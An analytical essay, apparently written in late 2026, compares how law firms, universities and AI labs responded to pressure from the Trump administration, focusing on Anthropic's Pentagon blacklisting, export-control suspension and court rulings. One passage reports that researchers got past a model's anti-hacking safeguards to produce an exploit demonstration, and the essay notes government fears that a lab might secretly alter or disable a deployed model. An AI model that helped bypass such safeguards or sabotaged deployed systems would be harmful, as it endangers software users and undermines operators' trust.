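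The two sides soon disagreed about what the firms owed. Trump said he would have them help coal companies with leasing and help the government negotiate tariffs, according to the ABA Journal's *After 4 BigLaw firms reach deals with Trump, their future may include*. Press reports quoted in The UnPopulist's *Trump Alters His 'Deal' with BigLaw and Wants to Extort Legal Services* said some White House officials thought the free work could include defending Trump or his allies in investigations. The firms had expected uncontroversial work, such as helping veterans. A&O Shearman wrote in a letter that its agreement covered $125 million of work in three areas and did not let the administration choose its clients, according to AlterNet's *'Complete independence'*.

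This was a second demand of a kind, though it was to do more under the old deal rather than to make a new one. The White House had trouble getting some of the firms to deliver the work, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The National Memo's *'Lost Leverage'*. The ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals?* says that Milbank partners also helped challenge Trump's tariffs and defended two New Jersey cities against the administration over immigration. Since no court would enforce the deals, the firms could break their promises too.

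They could do so partly because other firms had fought. By the summer of 2025, four judges had ruled such orders unconstitutional, so the threat of another was less frightening. In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump's Demands Ended up Losing* (2026), the civil rights lawyer John Relman says he thinks the administration revived its appeals because it would lose its leverage over the nine firms if the rulings stood. That is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence of its motive, and the administration may also have wanted to avoid looking weak.

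In July 2026, the government made new demands of law firms. The ABA had sued to stop what it called a policy of intimidating lawyers, and had requested White House records about Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal attorney, who negotiated the deals without being a government employee. *Trump administration discloses subpoenas to law firms in fight with US lawyer* (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026) reported that the Justice Department instead subpoenaed 14 law firms for their communications with Epshteyn. The department said it was only collecting the documents the ABA had requested. It also ordered the firms' leaders to testify, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), and some observers saw the move as pressure.

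Both the firms that settled and the firms that sued received subpoenas, but those that settled had less freedom to object. People familiar with the matter said that a settled firm that challenged its subpoena risked provoking the order it had settled to avoid, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trump Administration Subpoenas Law Firms, Escalating Pressure Campaign*. The firms that sued had injunctions against such orders. Even so, within days the department asked a judge to disqualify Susman Godfrey from representing the ABA, as Law & Crime (2026) reported. In October the ABA was still trying to serve Epshteyn with a subpoena and accused him of evading it, according to Law360's *Trump Adviser Ducking Service In Exec Orders Suit, ABA Says*.

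A deal with one president may also offend whoever holds power next. Democrats in Congress had already questioned the firms that settled about possible bribery and about lawyers who did work for the Commerce Department. Two days after the November 2026 midterm elections, Representative Jamie Raskin, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, said these firms could expect committee subpoenas in 2027, according to Political Wire's *Subpoenas Coming for Law Firms Who Capitulated to Trump* (2026).

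### Why the firms chose differently

Whether a firm settled or sued had more to do with who could leave and take its income with them than with its wealth or the strength of its case. The settling firms were among the richest in the world, and the firms that sued did not have obviously stronger cases.

*Why Big Law Firms Aren't Standing Together Against Trump's Assault* (Scheiber, 2025) traces Paul Weiss's position to its hiring. In 2011 the firm lured about half a dozen lawyers from a rival to win more business from Apollo, a private equity company, and in 2016 it hired Scott Barshay, a leading merger lawyer. By 2024 its profit per equity partner was more than $7.5 million, nearly double the 2007 figure after inflation. But clients often follow a particular lawyer, so partners who had brought in business could leave with it. After the deal, Paul Weiss's chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues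 that other firms had been "aggressively soliciting our clients and recruiting our attorneys".

John Morley, a law professor at Yale, has compared the collapse of a law firm to a bank run. Suppose a firm has 100 partners who each bring in $10 million a year, and fixed costs of $400 million for offices and junior staff. The partners share the remaining $600 million, or $6 million each. A rival offers any of them $5.5 million. If everyone stays, nobody should take the offer. But if 12 partners leave with their clients, the other 88 share $480 million, or about $5.45 million each, and the offer is now better than staying.

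So each partner should stay if they expect up to 11 colleagues to leave, and go if they expect 12 or more. The partners are in their own coordination game inside the firm. The government can set off departures without ruining the firm, by making partners believe that a dozen colleagues are nervous enough to leave. A quick settlement is one way for the chairman to calm them.

Lawyers who work on mergers and other deals have more reason to be nervous than litigators, who argue cases in court. Large mergers need approval from several federal agencies, so a deal lawyer's clients need the government's goodwill. Litigators are used to opposing the government, and many of their clients hire them for that. Rivals also compete harder for deal lawyers. Among the 100 highest-grossing firms, about 5,700 deal-making partners and 2,600 litigators had changed firms since 2018, according to the recruiting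 firm Macrae. These are totals rather than rates, so some of the gap may reflect a larger number of deal-making partners. WilmerHale, Jenner and Susman Godfrey all rely heavily on court work, and most of the settlers rely more on deals, though the division isn't perfect. Jenner said it did a lot of deal work, and one firm told Scheiber that its litigation clients were just as worried.

A firm's choice therefore depends partly on whose opinion counts inside it. Barshay headed Paul Weiss's corporate department and sat on the small committee that oversaw partners' pay. In *Scrappy or Strategic?*, Rapoport separates two games, one over who in the firm will decide and one over whether the firm should fight. She concludes that the structure and values of large law firms made Paul Weiss's settlement predictable, and that the firms that settled after it assumed a united front would never happen.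 Hundreds of firms signed a brief supporting those that sued, but almost none of the largest or most profitable did.

Frontier labs also depend on expensive researchers whom rivals try to hire, but so far the risk of losing them has favored resisting. The employees who spoke up in February and March 2026 wanted the labs to keep their limits, and Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI because it signed rather than refused. Mobile staff push a firm toward whatever they want, so a lab might lose many of them if it folded. This would change if its biggest business customers became nervous, because a lab's revenue depends on them as well as on its researchers.

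### The case for settling

Relman and other critics call the settlements a disaster for the firms. There is a serious case that most of the firms chose well.

All nine firms that settled had done so by mid-April 2025, before anyone knew how the lawsuits would end. The first final ruling against an order came on May 2. Even the firms that sued told the courts that the orders would be catastrophic for their businesses. A firm might also win its case and still lose worried clients, such as those that needed merger approvals.

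The settlements also cost the firms little. Paul Weiss promised $40 million of free work, about what five of its equity partners earned in a year, and could spread it over the rest of Trump's term. Large firms do a great deal of free work anyway. When members of Congress asked about the deals, most of the firms stressed that they would have done the promised work in any case, according to Above the Law. Skadden took on an immigration case that put it at odds with the White House, and Paul Weiss sued the Proud Boys, a far-right group, over a trademark. The firms may have settled by making promises that they could then neglect without losing much.

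In the summer of 2026, the legal commentator David Lat said that things had not turned out so badly for the firms that settled (Masnick, Cushing and Bode, *executive orders*). The subpoenas arrived a few weeks later, which weakens his point. But the firms that fought got subpoenas too, and by July 2026 the government had not issued a new order against any firm that settled. By the arithmetic above, a firm that settled once, faced one broad reading of the deal and one subpoena, and expected a new president in 2029 could easily have come out ahead.

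Much of the harm fell on people outside the settled firms and doesn't appear in those firms' accounts. Reuters found in July 2025 that dozens of large firms had cut back on free legal work, diversity programs and lawsuits that might bring them into conflict with the administration. Brown reports that people in politically sensitive cases, such as immigrants, have struggled to find lawyers who will work for free. Some nonprofits said firms that used to help them no longer returned their calls. Most of the 50 highest-grossing firms had also changed what their websites said about diversity, so the threats influenced many firms that had neither settled nor sued.

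The case for settling is weaker for an AI lab, because a lab would find it harder to neglect its side of the deal. A law firm can put off free work or choose cases it likes. A lab that gave up a safety limit would have to hand over a working model at the start. It would then have delivered everything it promised and would depend on the government to keep its word.

### Columbia, Harvard and the others

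Columbia University is the clearest example of an organization that conceded and then faced a second demand. In March 2025, the administration canceled about $400 million of Columbia's federal grants and contracts, accusing the university of failing to protect Jewish students. Two weeks later, Columbia accepted a list of demands that included stricter rules for protests and new oversight of its Middle East studies department, but the administration did not restore the money. In July, Columbia signed a second agreement. It agreed to pay $200 million over three years, plus $21 million to settle claims about its treatment of Jewish employees, and the administration agreed to restore most of the grants. An independent monitor reports on whether Columbia is complying, but this does not by itself make the government comply.

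Brown University agreed the same month to spend $50 million over ten years on workforce training in Rhode Island. The White House still sent it the compact in October, and Brown refused. The University of Virginia also refused the compact, then within a week made a separate agreement with the Justice Department. The university paid nothing but had to report regularly on its compliance with the administration's reading of civil rights law. In November, Cornell agreed to pay or invest $60 million, and Northwestern agreed to pay $75 million.

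Harvard rejected the administration's demands in April 2025 and sued after the government froze more than $2 billion of its research funding. While the case was under way, the government also tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students. After a judge reversed the funding cuts in September, the government appealed, and in February 2026 Trump demanded $1 billion from the university. Relman wrote in April 2026 that Harvard was winning, but a year of court victories had not stopped the government from pursuing the university.

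Columbia's experience supports the fear that one concession leads to another, but Harvard's shows that a government may also come back after losing in court. Harvard was still in a stronger position in one important respect, because it had a ruling to rely on when the next threat came. Its endowment of about $50 billion, the largest of any university, also let it wait for a ruling that might have come too late for a poorer college.

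### What the comparison can show

Relman writes that profits per partner rose in 2025 at all four law firms that sued, and that the firms that settled have lost partners and clients. According to Brown, at least 11 large corporations were moving work away from the settled firms, and Morgan Stanley's top lawyer was looking for firms that had not made deals. But several of the settled firms also expected strong results for 2025. One year's profits and a list of departing clients are weak evidence about the effects of settling, particularly because Relman, one of the main sources, campaigned against the settlements. Any damage to recruiting would take years to appear.

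Better figures would still leave a problem, because the firms chose whether to fight. Suppose there are two kinds of firm, whose profits would change by the following percentages.

| | Sues | Settles |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly court work** | +5 | −5 |
| **Mostly deals** | −30 | −2 |

If each firm makes its best choice, the court firms sue and gain 5, and the deal firms settle and lose 2. A journalist who compared the two groups would conclude that suing is worth 7 points, but a deal firm that sued would lose 30. Real firms may differ from this example, but rising profits at Jenner or Susman Godfrey don't show what would have happened to Kirkland had it sued.

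The two groups also faced different choices. All four firms that sued were already under an order, so they had something specific to ask a judge to strike down. Of the nine that settled, only Paul Weiss was. So four of the five firms under an order sued, which suggests that firms resist more often once they have been punished and have less left to protect by settling. A fairer test would compare each firm with similar firms that Trump never threatened, matched by how much of their work is litigation and how much is deals.

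Even that test would miss part of what the lawsuits achieved, because they also helped the firms that settled. The injunctions made a new order less likely to survive, which helped the settlers take on cases that the administration disliked and be slow with the work they had promised. If all 13 firms had settled, there would have been no rulings, and the White House could have insisted on its own reading of every deal. Comparing the firms that settled with those that sued therefore makes settling look better than it would have been if every firm had done it.

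A firm was most comfortable if it settled cheaply while other firms paid for the lawsuits. Firms that see this have a reason to leave the fighting to others, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The AI labs that signed with the Pentagon in 2026 were in a similar position. If Anthropic wins in court, its rivals will be safer from similar designations without having paid for the lawsuit or lost a contract.

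## What each side can withhold or destroy

A lab can leave resistance to others only until the government makes a demand of the lab itself. It then has to judge how badly each side can hurt the other. Leverage here means the harm one side can do to the other, minus the harm it does to itself in the process. Suppose the Pentagon can take away business worth 30 to a lab, but would then have to use a worse model and so lose 10 itself. The Pentagon's leverage is 20. If the lab refuses to sell, the Pentagon loses the same 10 and the lab loses a contract worth 4, so the lab's leverage is 6.

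The most destructive threat may be the least useful, because leverage is the harm a threat would do to its target minus the harm it would do to the side making it. If seizing a lab would do 100 units of harm to the lab and 120 to the government, the government's leverage would be −20, and the lab could reasonably doubt that the government would go ahead. A government may still carry out such a threat if it expects other labs to become more obedient.

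### From canceled contracts to seizure

Canceling Anthropic's contract hurt the company very little. The $200 million agreement ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year. Particle News puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in February (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at about $14 billion, more than a hundred times that amount. Trump's order extended the loss to civilian agencies. Within days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, State Department staff had instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons had sent stop-work orders.

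Pressure on contractors can do more damage, and much of the harm falls on other companies. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity", read literally, would have gone much further. According to Anthropic, Amazon and Google each own at least 10 percent of the company. PitchBook (2026) calls them its largest investors and its largest revenue counterparties. Both also do business with the Pentagon and supply computing power that Anthropic needs to run Claude. If the ban had stopped them from renting servers to Anthropic, the company might have been unable to serve most of its customers. The government never enforced the ban that way. Doing so would have forced its own cloud suppliers to choose between the Pentagon and a company in which each held a stake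 worth roughly $90 billion by May.

Revoking security clearances would probably weaken OpenAI's safety limits more than Anthropic's. Anthropic hands over a model and does not watch how the Pentagon uses it, while OpenAI counts its security-cleared engineers among its safeguards. The government could remove that safeguard by withdrawing their clearances, without changing the contract.

The Defense Production Act would let the government try to compel a lab instead of punishing it. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, points out that governments have mostly used the act to steer physical goods, such as steel during the Korean War and medical supplies during the COVID pandemic. The simplest way to use it on a lab would be to order a model the lab already sells, on the government's terms. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was only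 a contract term, so an order without it would have removed that limit at once. But the Pentagon would have received a model that rivals could overtake within months. If the lab had also trained its limits into the model, the government would have had to order it to train a new one. It is unclear whether the act covers a product that does not exist yet, or how an official would specify one.

Outright seizure is harder still. In jhallard's scenario, staff whom the government forces to retrain a model work less hard, and a few senior researchers resign. Investors grow nervous, and the lab can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees the lab's debts in return for board seats and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. This is a thought experiment by someone from the industry, but the mechanism is plausible because California does not enforce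 noncompete agreements and many leading researchers are rich enough to quit. Meta hired top researchers from rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and, in jhallard's judgment, still had not caught up.

The argument is stronger for the industry as a whole than for any one lab, though. If Anthropic's researchers left for OpenAI or Google, they would join companies that already supply the Pentagon. The government could lose fairly little by destroying one lab, as long as rival labs hired its staff.

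### Eighteen days in June

The government's most powerful tool so far has been export controls, the laws that restrict what technology may go to foreigners. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations that defend software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

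At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without a license. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

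The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused. Sacks said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

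Models that help hackers are a legitimate subject for government regulation because they could do great harm. Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block models that outside testers find too dangerous. But officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking skills. Hegseth posted in celebration that the order proved the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, but he did not issue the order, so his post is weak evidence of why Commerce acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

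The legal basis was plausible but untested. Just Security explains that Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a license, and has often done so to stop sales of chips to China. Rozenshtein writes that the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. When a foreigner uses Fable, the model stays on the server and only its answers are sent abroad, and it is unclear whether that counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted the existing law covered it.

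On June 26, Commerce let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the rest of the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable on July 1. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work it was already doing.

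The government could issue the order easily. Kessler said that it had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one. It stopped Anthropic from selling its best products to anyone, whereas the February measures mostly threatened sales connected to the government. Keeping the order in force was harder, because American agencies and companies lost Mythos too, and a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. The partial approval of June 26 made that easier. The government and its chosen companies got Mythos back while the general public still had no Fable, so Commerce could have kept up the pressure for longer.

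Nothing public suggests that Commerce asked Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance or weapons, and Anthropic mostly agreed to things it already favored. The episode is therefore evidence of how exposed a lab is, not of a lab giving up a safety limit. But Commerce could use the same letter to back a different demand. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can restrict the spread of their models if they stay outside the voluntary testing framework that Trump ordered on June 2.

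### How replaceable the model is

A lab's main leverage is that it can withhold its next model, because it may be unable to withdraw one it has already delivered. Once the Pentagon has installed Claude on its systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. This helped Anthropic answer the charge that it might sabotage military operations, but it also kept Anthropic from retaliating for the blacklisting by switching Claude off.

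Trump also gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. Suppose the Pentagon suffers 5 units of harm for each month without a capable model, and a replacement takes eight months to install. Losing Claude immediately would cause 40 units of harm, while keeping it for six more months would reduce that to 10. Anthropic's offer to help with the move made its refusal easier to defend, but it also meant that punishing Anthropic would hurt the Pentagon less. Each rival that signed with the Pentagon reduced that harm further by shortening the time needed to install a replacement.

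A lab can regain what it has lost by building a better model. On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, although the Pentagon was still defending its claim that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules to let other agencies use Mythos too.

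That advantage may not last long because, according to jhallard, the leading labs overtake one another within weeks or even days. It is also risky, since agencies wanted Mythos for its skill at hacking and Commerce restricted it two months later for the same skill.

### Staff, industry, investors and foreign allies

Employees of rival labs gave Anthropic unusually public support. The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" began with nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google, according to The Decoder. It had more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. It later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. More than 100 people who work on AI at Google also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the limits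 Anthropic had set. Dean then joined 36 other Google and OpenAI employees in a legal brief backing Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. A later version that Judge Lin cited in August had 38 signers.

Google signed with the Pentagon anyway. Close to 600 of its employees opposed the deal in another letter, which later grew to about a thousand signatures. In 2018, a petition with thousands of signatures and several resignations had led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven said the outcome was different this time because layoffs have made workers less secure and Google has closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organize. Signing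 a letter is also a much smaller sacrifice than quitting, and most of those who signed in 2026 seem to have stayed.

A lab's staff can also be a weakness. Commerce's order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models, and Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. A lasting rule would make it hard for any American lab to hire abroad.

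The technology industry mostly objected to the punishment and took no side on Anthropic's limits. Microsoft (2026) filed a brief on March 10 supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary order against the government. On April 22, four trade associations (TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council) filed the *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (TechNet, 2026). They described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Members that had used Claude to help build products for the government did not know whether they had to rebuild them. The associations argued that technology companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk if a dispute over contract terms can end in a blacklisting.

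If companies acted on that warning, punishing a lab would do more harm to the Pentagon. So far the evidence suggests they haven't, since eight companies, including Microsoft, signed agreements with the Pentagon in May. An association's brief also lets a member object without signing its own name, which is safer for the member, but the government learns little about what that member would do.

Several investment firms and foundations, including Omidyar Network, also filed briefs for Anthropic. Anthropic's appeal brief does not list Amazon or Google among its supporters, though they had far more money in the company. Amazon's position was especially awkward because its researchers' findings led to the June order.

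Foreign allies could do little in June. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but the order cut off British users along with everyone else. The partial approval covered American organizations first, and when Anthropic restored Fable, it was still negotiating with the US government over access to Mythos for partners abroad. A foreign government that wants an American lab's best model needs Washington's permission, and so has little leverage over Washington.

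### Losses claimed and money earned

In March, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work were at risk. He estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue across the whole business by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. He also expected Anthropic to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that businesses would "put pencils down" on projects with Anthropic.

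Rao was making the case for a company in court, and his larger figure depended on how many customers would read Hegseth's ban in the broadest way. On March 26, after four weeks, Lin blocked the measures she was reviewing, so nobody found out whether he was right. The other designation stayed in force, but it mainly affected sales connected to the Pentagon.

Anthropic's total sales rose quickly throughout the dispute. The figures below come from Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, BingX's *Anthropic annual revenue races past $19 billion* (2026) and Particle News.

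| Date | Annualized revenue | Stage of the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating |
| March 5, 2026 | Above $19 billion | Trump had ordered agencies to drop Claude six days earlier |
| Around June 1 | $47 billion | Lin's injunction was in force, and eight other companies had signed with the Pentagon |
| July | Above $65 billion | Anthropic had restored Fable and Mythos |

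Anthropic's revenue figures show no clear gain or loss from the dispute. Revenue had already more than doubled by March 5, and most of that growth must have come before the public break. Growth averaged roughly 40 percent a month both in the two months before that date and in the three months after it. The figures are rough, and Weiss Ratings warns that Anthropic may count sales through cloud partners more generously than its rivals do.

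The dispute probably helped Anthropic with consumers. Claude reached the top of Apple's app chart on February 28, the day after Trump's order, and a change in the product is unlikely to explain that timing. But free downloads bring in little money by themselves. LightSource attributes billions of dollars in annualized revenue to Claude Code, a programming tool that developers and large companies were increasingly using. A company that buys it to write software faster may not care about Anthropic's position on weapons.

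The better explanation is that Anthropic could resist because its product was strong. Customers had reason to wait for the courts before switching, and investors had reason to keep funding it. In late May they invested $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, up from about $380 billion in early March. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute.

### Whether another lab could have refused

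Bove writes that Anthropic still relies heavily on federal contracts, but Rao's figures suggest that hundreds of millions of dollars from the Pentagon would be a small part of the company's revenue. Another lab might depend much more on federal money.

Suppose a lab has $100 million in yearly sales, 60 percent of them to federal agencies and their contractors. It spends $120 million a year and has $30 million in the bank. If its federal customers left, it would lose $80 million a year and run out of money in four and a half months. It might survive the four weeks Anthropic took to win its first injunction, provided its customers came back afterward. It would not survive the six months Anthropic waited for Lin's final ruling unless it cut staff or found new investors, and investors would be wary of a company the government had just called a security danger. It would also need good lawyers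 willing to oppose the administration. Anthropic hired WilmerHale, one of the four law firms that had sued over Trump's orders.

A lab's dependence on federal work matters more than its size. A small lab that sold only to hospitals could refuse the Pentagon and lose almost nothing, though the Pentagon might never ask it for anything. The lab in the most danger sells mostly to the government and has a model that is good enough for the Pentagon to make demands but that several rivals could replace.

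Size offers much less protection against export controls. A letter from Commerce can stop a lab's best model from reaching its customers whether or not the lab has ever sold to the government, and a large lab has more sales to lose. The order alarmed investors while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, described the problem as the government's power to shut the company down. Bove thought open hostility with the administration and the risk that the government might turn the models off again could both hinder the sale. A lab that wants to sell shares therefore has a reason to avoid the next dispute, even if its product is strong.

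## What courts change

Anthropic's customers could wait before switching partly because a judge might soon lift the penalties. A judge can help the lab itself even more by substituting for the allies it lacks.

In the two-lab game, folding gets a lab 5, a successful joint challenge gets it 7, and resisting alone gets it 4 − r, where r is the extra penalty for a lone resister. Suppose the lab can sue, and has a probability w of winning a ruling that cancels the penalty and leaves its safety limit intact. Winning gets it 7, the same as a successful joint challenge, so resisting alone is at least as good as folding when w is at least (1 + r)/(3 + r). The same formula gave how sure a lab must be that its rival will also resist. If r is 3, a lab with a two-in-three chance of winning in court can resist without waiting for its rival.

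But a court that stops the government from punishing a lab will not usually make the Pentagon buy from that lab. If the lost contract is worth 1, winning in court is worth only 6, and the lab needs an 80 percent chance of winning to do as well as it would by folding. Suppose the lab also suffers harm worth 0.5 that the ruling does not undo, because the ruling came late, it covered only some of the measures, or the government disobeyed it. The lab then needs a chance of about 89 percent. If that harm reaches 1, even a certain win is worth only 5, the same as folding.

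### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. Both list sabotage and efforts to "maliciously introduce unwanted function". § 3252 is about adversaries and ends its list with "otherwise subvert", while § 4713 applies to any person and ends its list with "otherwise manipulate". Heads of other agencies can use § 4713 too. Under § 4713, companies have 60 days to challenge an exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review it. Anthropic therefore filed both cases on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

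Judge Lin acted first, on March 26, blocking Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation until she could decide the case. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, but did not ask for her order to be suspended on an emergency basis. Both sides later agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Officials obeyed Lin's order, at least formally. AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that the administration removed the labels and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude.

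On April 8, D.C. Circuit judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the § 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. Until they ruled on the case, contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

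The judges also said Anthropic had not shown that the penalty chilled its speech while the case was under way. This makes it awkward for a lab to resist alone, because continuing to criticize the government seems to prove that the penalty has not silenced it. Lin asked instead whether the measures would deter a person of ordinary firmness, and she considered trade associations whose members feared the same treatment. In a coordination game, those members' fear matters more than Anthropic's, because they decide whether the first company to refuse gets any help.

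### Refusal or criticism

On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. On September 25 Katsas and Rao held that it had not. Both courts accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the government had seriously harmed the company, but they disagreed about why the government had done so.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied heavily on Michael's memorandum of reasons, which said that Anthropic's risk level rose when it began engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media the day after Amodei published his refusal, before anyone had prepared the formal findings. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Judge Lin did not believe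 this, because the two limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude, and the private emails had stayed respectful. The government's lawyers had also said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that, given this fear, signing the clause would not have prevented the punishment.

Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the order of events. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a $200 million contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the talks continued. The Pentagon acted only after he refused the contract clause. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's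 insults because such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official act is lawful. He thought Hegseth's post, despite the insults, was about the clause Amodei had refused.

The disagreement is partly about which speech to consider. Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the Pentagon did not punish Anthropic for its general views. It is much weaker evidence about Amodei's February 26 statement, which both refused the clause and criticized the government, so the timing cannot show whether the Pentagon was responding to the refusal or the criticism.

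The courts also placed the burden of proof differently. Suppose a caterer writes to a newspaper, refusing to serve wine at city banquets and calling the mayor a drunk. The next day the city bars the caterer from all city work. The insult clearly played some part, but nobody can tell whether the refusal alone would have led to the ban. Under Lin's test the city loses, because it has to prove that it would have imposed the ban without the insult. As Katsas stated the test, the caterer has to prove that the insult caused the ban, and would probably lose. The burden of proof cannot explain the whole difference between the courts, though, because Katsas saw no causal connection at all.

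The two rulings are easier to reconcile if Anthropic's refusal of a contract term led to its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain and the publicity widened the punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion, which the refusal can plausibly explain. Lin was also reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which the refusal explains poorly because most civilian agencies had no part in the dispute.

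That difference in scope also affected how much freedom Lin gave the government. Courts let officials restrict the speech of employees and contractors more than that of the public, if they have a good enough practical reason. Lin held that this rule covers decisions such as ending a contract, but not making a public example of a company, which goes well beyond such decisions. When she asked at a hearing whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

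### What makes a vendor a risk

Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at "overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth's letters to Congress left out the required discussion of milder measures. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk of future updates.

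The D.C. Circuit majority read § 4713 much more broadly. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, describes the reasoning. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither word requires a bad motive, and the question for the majority was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, so the company controls how its product works in a way that can deny the Pentagon a use.

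At the hearing in May, Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she argued that Congress wrote § 4713 against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She did not reach the First Amendment question, because she thought the statute did not cover Anthropic.

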